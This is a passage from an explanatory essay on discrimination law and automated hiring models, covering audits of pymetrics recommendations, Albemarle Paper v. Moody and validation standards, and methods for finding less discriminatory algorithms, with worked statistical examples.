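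| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Average ratio across positions | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) |

Every pooled ratio is well above the four-fifths threshold. But about 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group. If these applicants had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have succeeded. The average ratio for Black applicants was 0.94 in sales jobs but 0.65 in architecture and engineering, where the researchers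 examined only eight positions. Gaps between men and women were rare.

The method probably exaggerates some gaps. It compares each group with whichever group did best for that position, and with several groups of modest size, the top group's lead will often be partly luck. This helps explain why even white applicants average 0.96. But about 60% of applicants did not state their race, which kept many positions out of the analysis, and the researchers think they have undercounted the total harm.

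The figures also do not establish unlawful discrimination. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, and the researchers could not check whether the models predicted good work or whether a less discriminatory model was available. They did not see what employers did with the recommendations. Résumé-screening software from other vendors might behave differently.

### How pooling hides a gap

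In the pymetrics data, pooling mostly diluted the gaps, because the positions with large ones were outnumbered by those without. Pooling can even reverse a gap if groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a vendor's models recommend Black applicants at three-quarters of the white rate for both of an employer's positions:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black impact ratio |
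|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 480 of 800 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Office job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 1.00 |

The pooled figures suggest that Black applicants do better, but only because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias each year and to publish the results. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data collected from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues say the guidance's worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating impact ratios. An audit done that way would have given pymetrics a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed all 82 positions. The law is also weak because employers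 have considerable discretion over whether it applies to them.

Splitting the data too finely can also hide a gap. Suppose two branches of a firm use the same model, and each selects 45 of 150 men and 21 of 100 women. Neither branch's gap is significant, with a z of 1.58. Combined, the branches have the same numbers as the first worked case, where z is 2.24. Auditors can avoid both problems by comparing groups within each position and then adding up the shortfalls. This uses every record without comparing warehouse applicants with office applicants.

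### Rejection everywhere

Group figures do not show whether the same individuals keep losing out. Creel and Hellman had argued in theory that a shared algorithm could shut people out of many jobs, and Creel later co-wrote the pymetrics study, which tested for this in practice. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 3% of people would be rejected from all four. A more careful comparison, using the actual rejection rate at each position, also found more repeated rejection than independence would predict.

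Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, failed every time. The main cause is probably that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so different models, often with similar weights, score the same results. Employers occasionally shared a model, but few applicants were scored by the same one twice.

To see whether these applicants had just chosen unsuitable jobs, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 random applicants through 495 models, and got usable results for 939 of them. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models. But people can't apply everywhere, so the researchers then simulated applicants who tried a wider but still realistic range of jobs. These applicants would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

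As a comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection there was about as common as independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the economists designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent recruiters who never spoke to each other would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers had no measure of ability, so they can't show how much of the repeated rejection was a mistake, but their results do show that applying to several employers gives people fewer separate chances than they probably think.

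### Matching the old selection rates

If recruiters' decisions needed a defence, a model that reproduces their selection rates needs one too, because the law compares women's selection rate with men's, not the model's rates with the recruiters'. Suppose the recruiters interviewed 30% of men and 21% of women, and the model selects the same shares from the same files. The impact ratio is still 0.70. A firm can use the unchanged rates to show that automation has not widened the gap. This is useful to check because even an accurate copy can widen a gap. In the earlier example, removing a panel's random errors lowered the impact ratio from 0.55 to 0.42.

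The model may also select different people even when the rates match. The recruiters may have chosen 42 women with strong references, while the model chose 42 others who had never taken a career break. The firm would have to compare the decisions person by person to find out.

A model that copies past decisions can turn a statistically doubtful gap into a clear one. Suppose the firm has only the 250 decisions in the second worked case, where luck could plausibly explain the difference. It trains a model that reproduces the same rates, then uses the model on 10,000 men and 10,000 women. The impact ratio is still 0.70, but z is now 14.6. The recruiters could perhaps have blamed the gap on an unusual batch of applicants, but the firm no longer can, because its model has applied the pattern to 20,000 people.

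## Does predicting past decisions accurately justify them?

An employer whose model has a disparate impact must show that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The vendor may point out, as evidence, that the model's outputs matched the decisions of the firm's recruiters on 90% of old files.

That figure is weak evidence even of how well the model copies the recruiters. If they interviewed 100 of 1,000 applicants, a program that rejected everyone would agree with them on the other 900, or 90%. A model that picked 100 people, only 50 of whom the recruiters had also picked, would agree with them on 90% too. At the Fortune 500 firm that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters interviewed about 5% of applicants, so a program that rejected everyone would have agreed with them on about 95%.

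No measure of agreement with the recruiters shows that they chose well. This includes better statistics the vendor could report, such as the share of the recruiters' choices that the model also selected. The St George's program matched its panel's decisions very closely and reproduced the panel's discrimination.

### Albemarle Paper v. Moody

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) is the leading case on what an employer has to prove. Albemarle ran a paper mill with about 650 workers in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. Employees moved up "lines of progression" from simpler jobs to harder ones, and until 1964 the company reserved the skilled lines for white workers.

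Albemarle required applicants for its skilled lines to have a high school diploma, and kept the rule even after concluding that it did not improve the workforce. Applicants also had to pass two tests. The Beta Examination was meant to measure non-verbal intelligence, and the Wonderlic, which Duke Power had also used, verbal ability. Albemarle added the Wonderlic in 1963 and took its pass mark of 18 from national norms. It never checked whether people who scored 18 did better work at the mill, partly because of the expense. After 1964 Black workers could transfer to the skilled lines if they passed both tests, but few did. White employees already in those lines could stay without passing, and some in senior jobs could not pass.

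Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job-related. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which plant officials carried out without his supervision. They tested 105 current employees, only four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs mostly near the top of the lines. Two supervisors then compared each employee with the others in the same group. The supervisors did not know the test scores, which was good practice, but their only instruction was to decide which employee "did a better job than the person they were rating against", whatever job each held.

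The psychologist correlated the scores with the average of the two rankings. Beta scores had a statistically significant correlation with the rankings in only three of the ten groups, and scores on both tests had one in only two. Among eight stock-room workers, the Beta's correlation was −0.50, meaning higher scorers tended to rank lower, although eight people are too few to prove anything. The trial judge accepted the study as proof that the tests were job-related, but the appeals court and the Supreme Court disagreed.

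Justice Stewart, writing for six justices, found several faults in the company's study. Nobody had analysed the skills each job required, so there was no basis for applying a result from one job to another. A test that picks out the best senior workers may not be suitable for choosing beginners, unless most beginners soon reach the senior jobs. The employees in the study were experienced and nearly all white, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. Stewart also noted that the company's own officials had run the study just before a trial, and said courts should examine such studies with great care.

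Stewart's criticism of the rankings matters most for learned systems. He accepted that employers may use supervisors' opinions to check a test, but nobody could tell what these supervisors had considered, whether they had considered the same things, or whether any of them had applied a stable standard. The company therefore could not show that the rankings reflected ability to do the job.

Recruiters' past decisions have the same defect, usually in a worse form. Albemarle's supervisors had at least seen the employees work, whereas a recruiter who rejects a résumé has never met the applicant. Recruiters' vague opinions should therefore not justify a model, since even the supervisors' opinions could not justify Albemarle's test.

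Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but feared that strict rules would force employers to choose between an "impossibly expensive and complex" study and hiring by quota. Chief Justice Burger, who had written *Griggs*, criticised the majority for its "wooden application" of the EEOC's guidelines. The Court left the remedy to the trial judge and did not ban the tests outright.

### Three kinds of validation

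The guidelines in *Albemarle* were an earlier version of the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which accept three kinds of evidence that a selection method is valid.

| Kind of validity | What the employer has to show | Example for the sales job |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict important elements of job performance, or correlate significantly with them | Applicants with higher scores go on to sell more |
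| Content | The test is a representative sample of important parts of the job | Applicants handle a practice call with a difficult customer |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic, and that characteristic is important for doing the job well | A questionnaire measures persistence, and persistent people sell more |

A 90% agreement rate is none of these. Getting an interview is not part of a salesperson's job, and a résumé is not a sample of that work. The vendor could call the score a measure of "what good recruiters look for", but would then have to show that this characteristic matters for the job.

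The Guidelines also cover the recruiters' own judgment. An employer whose informal, unscored method has a disparate impact should either remove the impact, convert the method to a scored one and validate it, or justify it in some other lawful way. Training a model on the recruiters' decisions produces scores but does not validate them.

For a criterion-related study, the employer has to check the measure of performance as well as the test. It can use output, error rates, lateness, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it shows that these matter in that job. Supervisors' ratings need more care because they are subjective. The employer should plan the rating method and instructions, and examine the results for anything that "would unfairly alter scores of members of any group", especially when the groups' average ratings differ. It must also keep selection scores from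 influencing the ratings. If managers can see that the model gave a new recruit 0.9, some will rate that recruit more generously, and the score will seem to predict performance partly because it influenced the rating.

The Guidelines set no minimum correlation. Their standard is statistical significance at the 5% level, which a correlation of 0.002 would reach in a million records. But they call for closer review when a weak correlation from a large study supports a method with a large disparate impact.

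They also limit what evidence an employer can accept from a vendor. A study done elsewhere counts only if it is sound, it covers a job with substantially the same main tasks as the employer's, and it addresses fairness to the groups in the employer's labour market. The method's reputation, popularity, promotional material and testimonials do not count as evidence.

The sales firm defended a penalty for long career breaks on the grounds that returners do not know the current products. The Guidelines weaken this defence, because they say employers should generally avoid selecting on knowledge that people normally pick up in a brief orientation if doing so has a disparate impact. If a two-day course would bring returners up to date, the firm should probably offer it.

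### When the ratings share the bias

A study can follow a sensible design and still validate a prejudice. Suppose half of a firm's applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and that a model's scores and a supervisor's ratings come about like this:

score = g + e₁

rating = g + e₂

Here g is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, so its variance is 1. The terms e₁ and e₂ are separate random noise, each with a variance of 1. Actual performance is unrelated to g, e₁ or e₂.

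The score and the rating each have a variance of 2, and the only thing they have in common is g. Their correlation is therefore:

1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The score's validity is 0.5 against the rating and 0 against performance. If the noise follows a bell curve and the firm hires everyone who scores above 1, it will hire 50% of group A and 2.3% of group B, an impact ratio of about 0.05. The people it hires will perform no better than people picked at random.

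Averaging two supervisors' ratings, as Albemarle did, makes the model look better. If the supervisors share the bias but the noise in their ratings is independent, validity rises from 0.5 to 0.58. Psychologists also commonly correct for noise in ratings by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. They often estimate reliability from how closely supervisors agree, which here is 0.5, so the corrected validity is 0.5 / √0.5, or 0.71. This correction assumes that supervisors agree because their ratings reflect performance, but in this example they agree only because they share a bias about group membership.

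The firm can detect this bias by calculating validity separately for each group. Within group A, g is the same for everyone, so the score and the rating are uncorrelated. The guidelines the Court applied in *Albemarle* called for separate results by race where feasible, but a study with four Black employees could not provide them.

Separate results for each group would miss a bias against something that varies within the group. If recruiters and supervisors both look down on career breaks, women who took one will get lower scores and lower ratings than women who did not, and the score will seem valid even when women are analyzed on their own. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on research into hiring methods, discusses how the match between what a method measures and what the criterion measures affects validity. A close match is normally desirable,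 but it can come from a shared prejudice. This is a particular risk for a model that copies recruiters, since supervisors at the same firm may well have the same ideas about who looks like a good salesperson.

Sales figures avoid the problem of opinion, provided that managers give everyone a fair share of the promising customers.

### How well common methods predict performance

A claim of validity is easier to judge when compared with what established methods achieve. For two decades the usual reference was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put ability tests and structured interviews near the top, with a validity of 0.51 each. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that most such figures were too high.

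The error came from a correction for applicants who were not hired. A firm that hires only high scorers can check a test only on high scorers, whose scores are bunched together, so the test's correlation with performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers adjust the correlation upward to compensate. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores falls to 60% of its original size, and the correction raises the correlation by 67%. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom firms had hired by some other method. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if that method has a correlation of 0.5 or less with the test, the spread usually stays above 90% of its original size, so little correction is needed. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction to these studies too.

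*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. The last column gives the chance, calculated from the new estimates, that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants would perform better, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
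|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Questions about a person's background, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

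Later data have lowered the estimated validity of ability tests to 0.23. Some psychologists dispute the revisions, arguing that leaving out a correction whenever information is missing understates validity, especially for ability tests. Validity also varies widely between workplaces. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, but in about one setting in ten their validity would be below 0.18. Combining methods helps. Across many combinations of one to five methods, Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47, only slightly below the 0.51 that the older figures gave.

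These figures mostly describe how well methods predict supervisors' ratings, so the problem of shared bias remains. They still suggest that copying recruiters is a poor starting point. Much of what recruiters do resembles an unstructured interview, and the sales model described earlier rewards years of experience, which predict very little. The background questions are the closest to a learned model, because researchers score the answers by how earlier employees with similar answers performed. These questions predict about twice as well as the unstructured interview.

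A firm also cannot assume that a model that closely reproduces interviewers' ratings will predict performance as well as the ratings do. Suppose the model's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.19 with performance. If the model's departures from the ratings are unrelated to performance, its scores will have a correlation of about 0.17 with performance. But that correlation could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.60, depending on whether the departures remove the interviewers' mistakes or their insights. The firm has to compare the model's scores with performance to find out.

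As of 2023, Sackett and colleagues did not yet have enough evidence on newer tools, such as game-based tests and automated scoring of interviews, to make a similar comparison.

### What necessity demands of a predictive model

Legal scholars and officials disagree about how much of this evidence the law requires. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst warned that the necessity defence may protect any model that predicts a plausible target. An employer could choose a respectable-sounding target, such as good performance reviews, and Pauline Kim later argued that this would make the defence nearly circular.

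The justification for a model that copies past decisions depends on whether "a recruiter would have chosen this person" counts as a plausible target. If it does, an employer that could not justify its recruiters' judgment under *Watson* could train a model on that judgment and offer the model's accuracy in matching it as the justification. Courts have good reason to refuse this, and *Albemarle* gives them a precedent. The problem is more serious for supervisors' ratings. Stewart could reject Albemarle's rankings because the instructions were so vague, but excellent instructions would not necessarily have kept two supervisors from applying a prejudice they shared.

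Others would require the employer to show that what the model predicts matters for the job. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes judging a model by whether it is based on the essential and important functions that an adequate job analysis has identified. It would also replace fixed tests of statistical significance with a more flexible test of reasonableness. Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, argues that claims of predictive accuracy distort the idea of business necessity. Alcorn would require employers to disclose and validate more once a challenger has shown a significant disparity.

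Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal question for any screening device is, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She cites a 2021 EEOC case against a trucking company that had rejected women as drivers because of a test it had no evidence to support. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. A model trained on that company's hiring decisions would have learned to reject them too, and its high rate of agreement with those decisions would not have justified rejecting women who had shown they could do the job.

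The Justice Department's 2026 opinion requires only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. A firm could say that its recruiters are experienced and that copying them saves time and makes decisions more consistent. That would probably be enough unless the model's criteria had no plausible link to the job. Albemarle would probably have won under this standard without any study, since the Office of Legal Counsel presumes that aptitude tests are job-related.

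| What the firm can show | Model must predict a plausible target | Target must matter for the job | Practice must have a rational purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with past recruiters | Enough only if a court accepts recruiters' choices as a target | Not enough | Probably enough |
| Its scores correlate with supervisors' ratings | Enough | Depends on what the supervisors rated, and how | Enough |
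| Its scores correlate with sales | Enough | Enough, if the correlation is strong enough for the size of the disparity | Enough |

The Office of Legal Counsel reasonably complains that validation is costly. It counts 34 items that the Uniform Guidelines treat as essential when an employer documents a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study. Small firms also have too few employees, since a firm needs scores and performance figures for nearly 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true validity of 0.2. The Guidelines do allow employers to run a joint study, use an existing study of a similar job, or test a sample of the work. And a firm that already has a model and computerised sales records can compare the two for far less than a proper study would have cost Albemarle in 1971.

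*Albemarle* is also easier to challenge than it used to be. The Court gave "great deference" to the EEOC's guidelines, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges have had to find the best reading of a statute for themselves. But in the 1991 Act Congress referred to the decisions before *Wards Cove*, which include *Albemarle*. The criticism of the rankings does not depend on deference either, because a correlation with an unknown standard is weak evidence whatever an agency thinks of it.

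Requiring proof that the target matters is therefore the better reading of the statute. It is the only one of the three standards that reliably separates recruiters' knowledge from their habits. A model that copied recruiters' decisions could still pass if its scores also predicted sales.

### When matching people is the purpose

For some work, agreement with human judgment is the right measure. Suppose an exam board publishes a marking scheme, and its senior examiners decide how the scheme applies to a set of sample essays. The board's standard then defines what a mark means, and candidates are entitled to have every marker apply that standard in the same way. A model that reproduces the senior examiners' marks therefore does what the board needs.

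This differs from résumé screening because the board has the authority to set the standard and did so openly. The sales firm also has authority over its hiring, but it never decided that career breaks should count against applicants.

The board can compare the model with its human markers. If ordinary markers agree with the senior examiners on 85% of essays and the model agrees on 90%, the model applies the standard more uniformly than the people it would replace. This comparison is fair only if the senior examiners marked without seeing the pupils' names.

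Accurately predicting examiners' marks justifies the mark an essay is given, but not every use of that mark. In *Griggs* the Court said that tests must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". If a warehouse hired packers by their essay marks and this had a disparate impact, the warehouse would have to show that the marks predicted good packing.

An employer can come close to the exam board's position with structured interviews. It can analyse the job, write questions and a scoring guide from that analysis, and check that trained interviewers' scores predict performance. A model that reproduces those scores from interview transcripts then has a target the employer has already justified. The employer should still check the model's scores against performance, because scores that differ slightly from the interviewers' can be much less valid.

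The overall rate of agreement can also hide a much lower rate for one group. Suppose the exam board's model agrees with the senior examiners on 900 of 1,000 essays, and that pupils still learning English wrote 100 of the 1,000. If 40 of the 100 disagreements are about these pupils' essays, the rate of agreement is only 60% for them, compared with about 93% for the other pupils. The board would then have good reason to keep human markers for the essays of pupils still learning English until it had corrected the model.

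## Is there a less discriminatory model that works as well?

An employer can prove that its model predicts good work and still lose a discrimination case if it refuses an alternative that would work as well with a smaller disparate impact. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) says that courts have rarely reached this last step of the test in lending cases, partly because regulators and lenders usually settle first. The step matters more for learned models, because a developer can retrain a small one in seconds and see whether the gap between groups has changed.

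### Equal accuracy, different people

Many models can predict equally well overall while giving different answers about particular people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants may be wrong about different applicants. One may wrongly reject mostly women, while the other spreads its mistakes evenly. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) therefore rejects the common assumption that each prediction problem has one best model and that any change made for fairness must reduce accuracy.

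Such differences arise easily. Training usually involves some chance, for example in which records the program learns from and in what order. Developers also choose which features to include and what type of model to fit, and they usually have several reasonable options.

A less discriminatory alternative (LDA) can be defined by two conditions, where t is the loss of performance that the user must tolerate:

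performance of the alternative ≥ performance of the original − t

disparity of the alternative < disparity of the original

Suppose a firm has 200 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and hires 100 people. It can choose between three models. A recruit who meets the sales target counts as a success.

| | Chosen from group A | Chosen from group B | Impact ratio | Successes among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
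| Model 1 | 65 (32.5%) | 35 (17.5%) | 0.54 | 70 |
| Model 2 | 55 (27.5%) | 45 (22.5%) | 0.82 | 70 |
| Model 3 | 50 (25%) | 50 (25%) | 1.00 | 69 |

If the firm uses Model 1, Model 2 is an LDA even when t is zero. Model 3 is not an LDA when t is zero, but it is when t is one success in 100. A firm that keeps Model 1 after someone has shown it Model 2 will probably lose a Title VII case, unless switching is expensive. Whether the firm must adopt Model 3 instead depends on t, and Title VII doesn't set a value for t.

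Regulators have not settled the question either. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more. Under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, the employer's judgment prevails if an alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable, so the firm could probably refuse Model 3. After switching to Model 2, it might not need a defence at all, because the impact ratio would satisfy the four-fifths rule and z would be 1.15, compared with 3.46 for Model 1.

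A difference of one success is also too small to measure on one batch of recruits. Models 1 and 3 can agree on at most 85 people. If they agree on 85, the comparison depends on the 15 people only Model 1 picks and the 15 only Model 3 picks. With success rates near 70%, luck would typically shift the difference between those two groups by two or three successes. The firm therefore has no good evidence that Model 3 is worse, and it can't conclude from the tie between Models 1 and 2 that they are equally good.

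### How far the gap can close

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when a smaller gap has to cost accuracy. They measure a model's usefulness as:

U = (share of good applicants selected) − λ × (share of bad applicants selected)

Here λ is the weight the firm puts on avoiding bad choices. A perfect model has a U of 1. If the groups have different shares of good applicants, a perfect model must select from them at different rates, so closing that gap must lower U.

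Suppose 100 of the 200 applicants in group A would succeed and 80 of the 200 in group B, and λ is 1. A perfect model selects exactly those 180 people, or 50% of group A and 40% of group B. A developer could equalise the rates by dropping 20 good applicants from group A, which lowers U by 20/180, or 0.11. Adding 20 bad applicants from group B is cheaper, because it lowers U by 20/220, or 0.09. The best model with no gap therefore has a U of about 0.91. Laufer and colleagues prove the general version, which allows some decisions to be random:

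U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of good applicants in each group, with b₁ the higher. If the original model's U is no higher than U*, some rule with no gap is at least as useful. A realistic model that selects 75% of good applicants and 25% of bad ones has a U of 0.5, far below 0.91. A firm that defends its disparity by saying that fairness always reduces accuracy is therefore wrong about most real models.

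The theorem covers every possible way of dividing up the applicants, including ways that would require knowing in advance who will succeed, so it does not show that anyone can build the better rule. Black, Koepke and colleagues claim that an LDA "almost always" exists. That is easy to accept if any improvement counts, but a firm may not be able to achieve a large improvement with the data it has.

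### Comparing models in court

A challenger who proposes a new model has to show how it would perform, although nobody has used it. Once a firm has deployed its own model, anyone with the applicants' records can calculate both models' selection rates. Accuracy is harder to check because nobody knows how the applicants the firm rejected would have done, a problem known as selective labels.

A useless rule can score perfectly when a firm measures accuracy on its development data, where it has outcomes, and disparity on later applicants. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a rule that selects everyone in the old data who succeeded and every new applicant. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but it can't help the firm choose between applicants. A large neural network can do something similar less visibly by memorising its training examples, which developers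 call overfitting.

Developers normally catch overfitting by testing a model on records they kept out of its training. In a lawsuit there may be no such records, because the challenger could have used all the available data to design the alternative. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA as a model "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller disparity. For two models of the same type, a court can usually compare measured results. But if a firm used a simple formula because it had little data, and the challenger offers a large neural network that looks better on the same data, the court would have to judge whether the improvement will hold on new data.

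Another difficulty is that a firm may be able to identify the less discriminatory model only in hindsight. Suppose two models looked identical during development and the firm picked one arbitrarily. A year of applications then shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. The later data are the best guide to which model the firm should use from now on, but it seems unfair to blame the firm for something it could not have known. Laufer and colleagues leave this tension for courts to resolve. The wording of Title VII may help, because a claim based on a less discriminatory alternative requires that the employer refused to adopt it, and a firm that switches when it sees the new evidence has not refused.

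### Ways to search

Lenders have traditionally looked for alternatives by examining one input at a time. Gillis and colleagues give the example of gross income, which understates what older applicants can afford because more of their income may be tax-free. A lender could adjust for that. But with hundreds of interacting features, a reviewer who examines them individually will miss many improvements and cannot show that none exist.

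Their own method searches all linear models, which add up weighted features as the sales model does. It uses mixed-integer programming, an optimisation technique, to find the model with the smallest disparity among those that meet the lender's requirements. If the search finds a better model, the lender or challenger can cite it as an LDA. If it establishes that no linear model qualifies, the lender has proof of that for the data in question. The proof would not rule out a different type of model, such as a decision tree, or a linear model with other features.

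Gillis and colleagues also use a stricter test of business need than equal accuracy. The alternative model must not reject a larger share of the people who would repay or approve a larger share of those who would default. Two equally accurate models can earn a lender different amounts. Suppose a lender loses $1,000 on each default and earns $250 on each repaid loan. If the alternative approves 20 more defaulters and 20 more good borrowers, it makes the same number of mistakes as the original model, but the lender is $15,000 worse off.

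For models in general, Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly in every case. This is a poor excuse for not searching, because they also show that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close as it likes to the best model. Getting close is enough if a less discriminatory model has to be better by some minimum amount.

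The simplest practical search is to retrain the model many times and keep the version with the smallest disparity. Laufer and colleagues tried this on Adult, a public dataset of people's incomes, with up to 100 random forests (models that combine many decision trees). They trained each on a different random sample and chose the one with the smallest disparity on separate data. On fresh data, the chosen model's disparity was smaller on average the more models they had trained, and its usefulness did not fall. But the more models they trained, the less likely they were to have picked the one that was really best, because the lowest measured disparity is partly luck.

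### When to stop

Hays and colleagues treat the search for a less discriminatory model as a stopping problem. A firm sets a cost for training another model and a value for each reduction in disparity, and it should stop when the expected gain from one more model is worth less than the cost. This is their answer to critics who object that a duty to search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better.

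The firm doesn't know that gain, but it can calculate an upper limit on it. The gain is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement can't exceed the current best disparity, u, because disparity cannot fall below zero. For the chance, Hays and colleagues prove a limit that depends only on t, now the number of models trained so far, and δ, the accepted risk that the guarantee fails:

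limit on the chance = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Suppose δ is 5% and the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points. After 101 models, the chance that the next one has a smaller gap is at most 7.3%, so another model would narrow the gap by at most 0.73 points on average. After 1,001 models, that maximum falls to about 0.1 points. The 7.3% limit is cautious, since the chance that the 102nd model in a random series has the smallest gap yet is only about 1%. The extra caution means the guarantee holds whenever the firm decides to stop, so the firm can look at the results as it goes along. With limited test data, the guarantee also requires the assumption that the best measured gap understates the chosen model's true gap at least as much later in the search as earlier.

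Hays and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets, covering incomes, employment in Alabama and mortgages in New York, with three common types of model. For each combination they drew 3,000 records, trained 5,000 models on parts of them, and repeated this 45 times with new draws. The difference between the highest and lowest disparity was often about 20%, while accuracy varied by less than 5% in almost every case. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the lowest disparity might reduce accuracy by about 5%.

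A short search achieved most of the reduction in disparity. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The stopping rule generally continued the search for tens of models longer than necessary, and it did worse with logistic regression and with the mortgage data. The researchers trained about 4 million models, including extra runs with software designed to reduce disparities, for an estimated $165 in computing costs.

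At these costs, a firm with a small model would struggle to argue that a search is too burdensome. But large lenders train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records. Retraining on that much data would probably cost more, and it would probably help less, since Hays and colleagues expect models to vary less with more data. Their guarantee also covers only repetitions of one training procedure, so a firm could show that another thousand runs would be pointless even if adding a feature or changing the type of model would have helped.

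*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing different types of model at the start, as a low-resource addition or alternative to adjusting one type. It also cites earlier work in which a method applied during training reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without lowering accuracy.

### Who has to find the alternative

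Title VII requires the challenger to find the alternative. A recent example is the Fourth Circuit's *Bomar v. Board of Education of Harford County* (2026). In 2019 a Maryland school district with a budget deficit made all its assistant principals reapply for their jobs. Principals scored each applicant's interview answers and listed their five preferred applicants, and the superintendent and other officials made the final choices. The district turned down 9 of the 88 white applicants and 4 of the 12 Black applicants, so Black applicants kept their jobs at about 0.74 times the white rate.

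Four Black women who lost their posts sued. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed without deciding that the process had a disparate impact, and accepted that the district had a legitimate need to let principals help choose their assistants. The women lost this claim because they had proposed no alternative that would meet that need with a smaller impact. The April 2026 decision is not binding precedent, but Constangy's *Disparate impact liability*, a law firm's advice to employers, cites it as evidence that courts still apply the traditional test despite the federal government's retreat.

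For instance, the women might have proposed keeping the interview scores and dropping the lists of five. To support that, they would have needed everyone's scores and a way to estimate who would have kept their jobs under that proposal. Someone challenging a learned model can in principle make such an estimate by running a revised model on the same applicants. But that requires access to the data, which the plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get.

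Black, Koepke and colleagues would require firms to search for less discriminatory algorithms. Developers already try out many versions of a model to improve its accuracy, so they could measure disparity at the same time. Rejected applicants rarely have the data, money or expertise to do the search. Firms that look only at accuracy are unlikely to find the fairer versions by accident. Black, Koepke and colleagues propose that a defendant should have to show, as part of its business necessity defence, that it made a reasonable search before using the model. They also recommend new regulations requiring firms to search for less discriminatory algorithms and adopt them. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the argument, argues that a model is hardly "necessary" if a firm could have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one with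 reasonable effort.

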